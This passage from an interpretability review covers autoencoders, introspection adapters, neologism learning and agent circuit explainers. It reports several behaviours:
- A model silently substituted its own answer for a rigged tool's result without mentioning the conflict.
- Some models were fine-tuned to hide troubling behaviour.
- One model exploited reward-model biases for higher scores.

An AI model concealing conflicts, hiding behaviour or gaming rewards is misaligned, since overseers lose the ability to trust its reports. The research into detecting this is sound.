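In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a calculation whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and used that instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph, the method used to trace Haiku's addition, supported this. Telling a stored answer from the tool's answer is a small step towards identifying a procedure, but it doesn't show how the model calculated 491. Fraser-Taliente and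 colleagues state that their method currently can't show which algorithms a model implements.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a text can contain enough information to reconstruct an activation and still misdescribe what the activation does. The copy that reconstructs activations contains the early layers of the original model. In the extreme case where the text is just "36 + 59 =", this copy could process the sum itself and arrive at a similar activation. The text would pass the test but be no more informative about the method than "the function I compute". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find texts that quoted parts of the input, though the texts are too short to reproduce long inputs in full.

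Interventions provide a better check. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers edited the autoencoder's text to mention a mouse, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. Claude then followed the edited plan for the rhyme about half the time. In another test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in a text about even numbers, and the model gave more odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that such a state influences the output, but argue that it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or merely a disposition towards certain answers.

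The texts also contain many false claims about the input, although their general themes are more reliable than their details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that results on all their tests improved early in training, but some results on uncovering hidden knowledge and deception could get worse later. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, limited the growth of false claims by training on the whole range of activations compatible with a text. Even a text without false claims may leave out the procedure. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) counts a claim as faithful if it is true of the activation, and explicitly doesn't require it to describe what the network computes next.

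### Reporting installed behaviour

*Introspection Adapters* again studies behaviour that experimenters installed. The researchers fine-tuned hundreds of versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known habit, such as always buying the cheapest home. They then trained one adapter that makes each version describe its own habit, and applied it to models with other habits.

One test used 56 models trained to hide a troubling behaviour. An AI investigator found the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next best tool. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models described their behaviour correctly at least some of the time. But the adapter often makes models report behaviours they don't have, usually ones from its training set. The researchers don't claim it produces introspection in the strict sense.

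The adapter was better at identifying individual habits than the goal behind them. One model had learned to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models score such recipes higher. The model reported 2 of the 52 habits without the adapter and 16 with it, but even with the adapter it never reported that it was trying to get high scores.

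Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success with this aim in a similar model based on Claude Haiku 3.5. Investigators using an autoencoder could discover that the model knew it was exploiting such biases, even without access to its training data. However, the autoencoder started as a copy of that model, so its weights contained the same knowledge. The objection by Li and colleagues therefore applies, since the words may have come from the copy rather than the activation. This is a minor problem for finding out what the model has learned, but a larger one for finding out whether that knowledge influenced a particular answer.

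### Asking what a new word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, avoid the problem of the changed copy by leaving the model's existing weights unchanged. They add a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B and train only the numbers that represent it, until including the word in a request produces a particular kind of answer, such as a flattering or wrong one. They then ask the model what the word means, though it has never seen a definition.

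To check a description, the researchers replace the new word with it and measure how far the model's behaviour moves from its usual level towards the level in the training examples. Averaged over seven concepts, the new word covered 92% of this distance, longer descriptions 83%, and the first synonym the model offered 25%. The quality of the descriptions varied by concept. A word that made the model use "like" very often covered 103% of the distance, but its description covered only 32%.

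Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for a new word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave much shorter answers. The synonym has the right effect on both models, but few people would understand "lack" to mean "brief", so it doesn't tell a human questioner what the new word does. In Hintikka's terms, it fails the conclusiveness condition for that questioner.

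This experiment comes close to testing a model's self-knowledge, because the same weights produce both the behaviour and the description. But the check compares only outputs, so it can't show whether a description affects the model through the same internal process as the new word.

### Agents that experiment from outside

An outside investigator that can experiment on a network needs no special access. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 84 small networks that other researchers had trained to carry out known programs. One network, for instance, calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". One component marks each "x", and another combines the marks into a fraction.

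The agents had to find out what each component did, but not which components mattered. For each one, they inspected its activations, proposed a role, then wrote and ran code to test the proposal. The best agent correctly sorted 79% of the components into five general types. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at finding out what a network computes than how it does so. It correctly described the overall task of 83% of the networks but scored only 0.59 out of 1 for its descriptions of individual components. Initial proposals were usually reasonable, and most failures came later, from incomplete tests or faulty code.

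Khan and colleagues also tried the agents on part of Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of 10 components. These explanations were judged only against an earlier analysis by other researchers, not against a known program. Outside agents are slower than a trained explainer, which answers at once, but other people can check and repeat the agents' experiments.

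### What the training can add

A trained explainer can be more accurate than some of its training material. The main study examined 100 feature descriptions that had scored zero and attributed only about 27 of them to errors by the explainer and more than 40 to poor Neuronpedia labels. One label described a feature as representing technical computing terms, but the feature was active on phrases such as "rather than". The explainer correctly described it as representing comparisons and contrasts.

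Training can correct for mistakes that vary from label to label, but not for mistakes that a method makes consistently. If a tracing method always misses the carry in addition, a model trained on its results will learn to leave the carry out of its explanations. When two procedures both pass every replacement test, as in some of the small networks discussed earlier, the model learns to report whichever one the method selects.

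The labels also limit what a model can learn. In the main study, they cover features, the effects of altered activations and the effects of hints, but not procedures such as keeping a running total. Researchers could label the procedures in networks like those the agents examined, because they know the programs those networks run. They could then train an explainer on some of these networks and test it on pairs of new ones that compute the same function in different ways. An explainer that recognized only the function would give the same answer for both networks in a pair.

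Researchers could also train Haiku to give the explanation that the trace supports when asked how it adds. But Haiku might only recite this explanation, as it apparently recited the schoolbook one.
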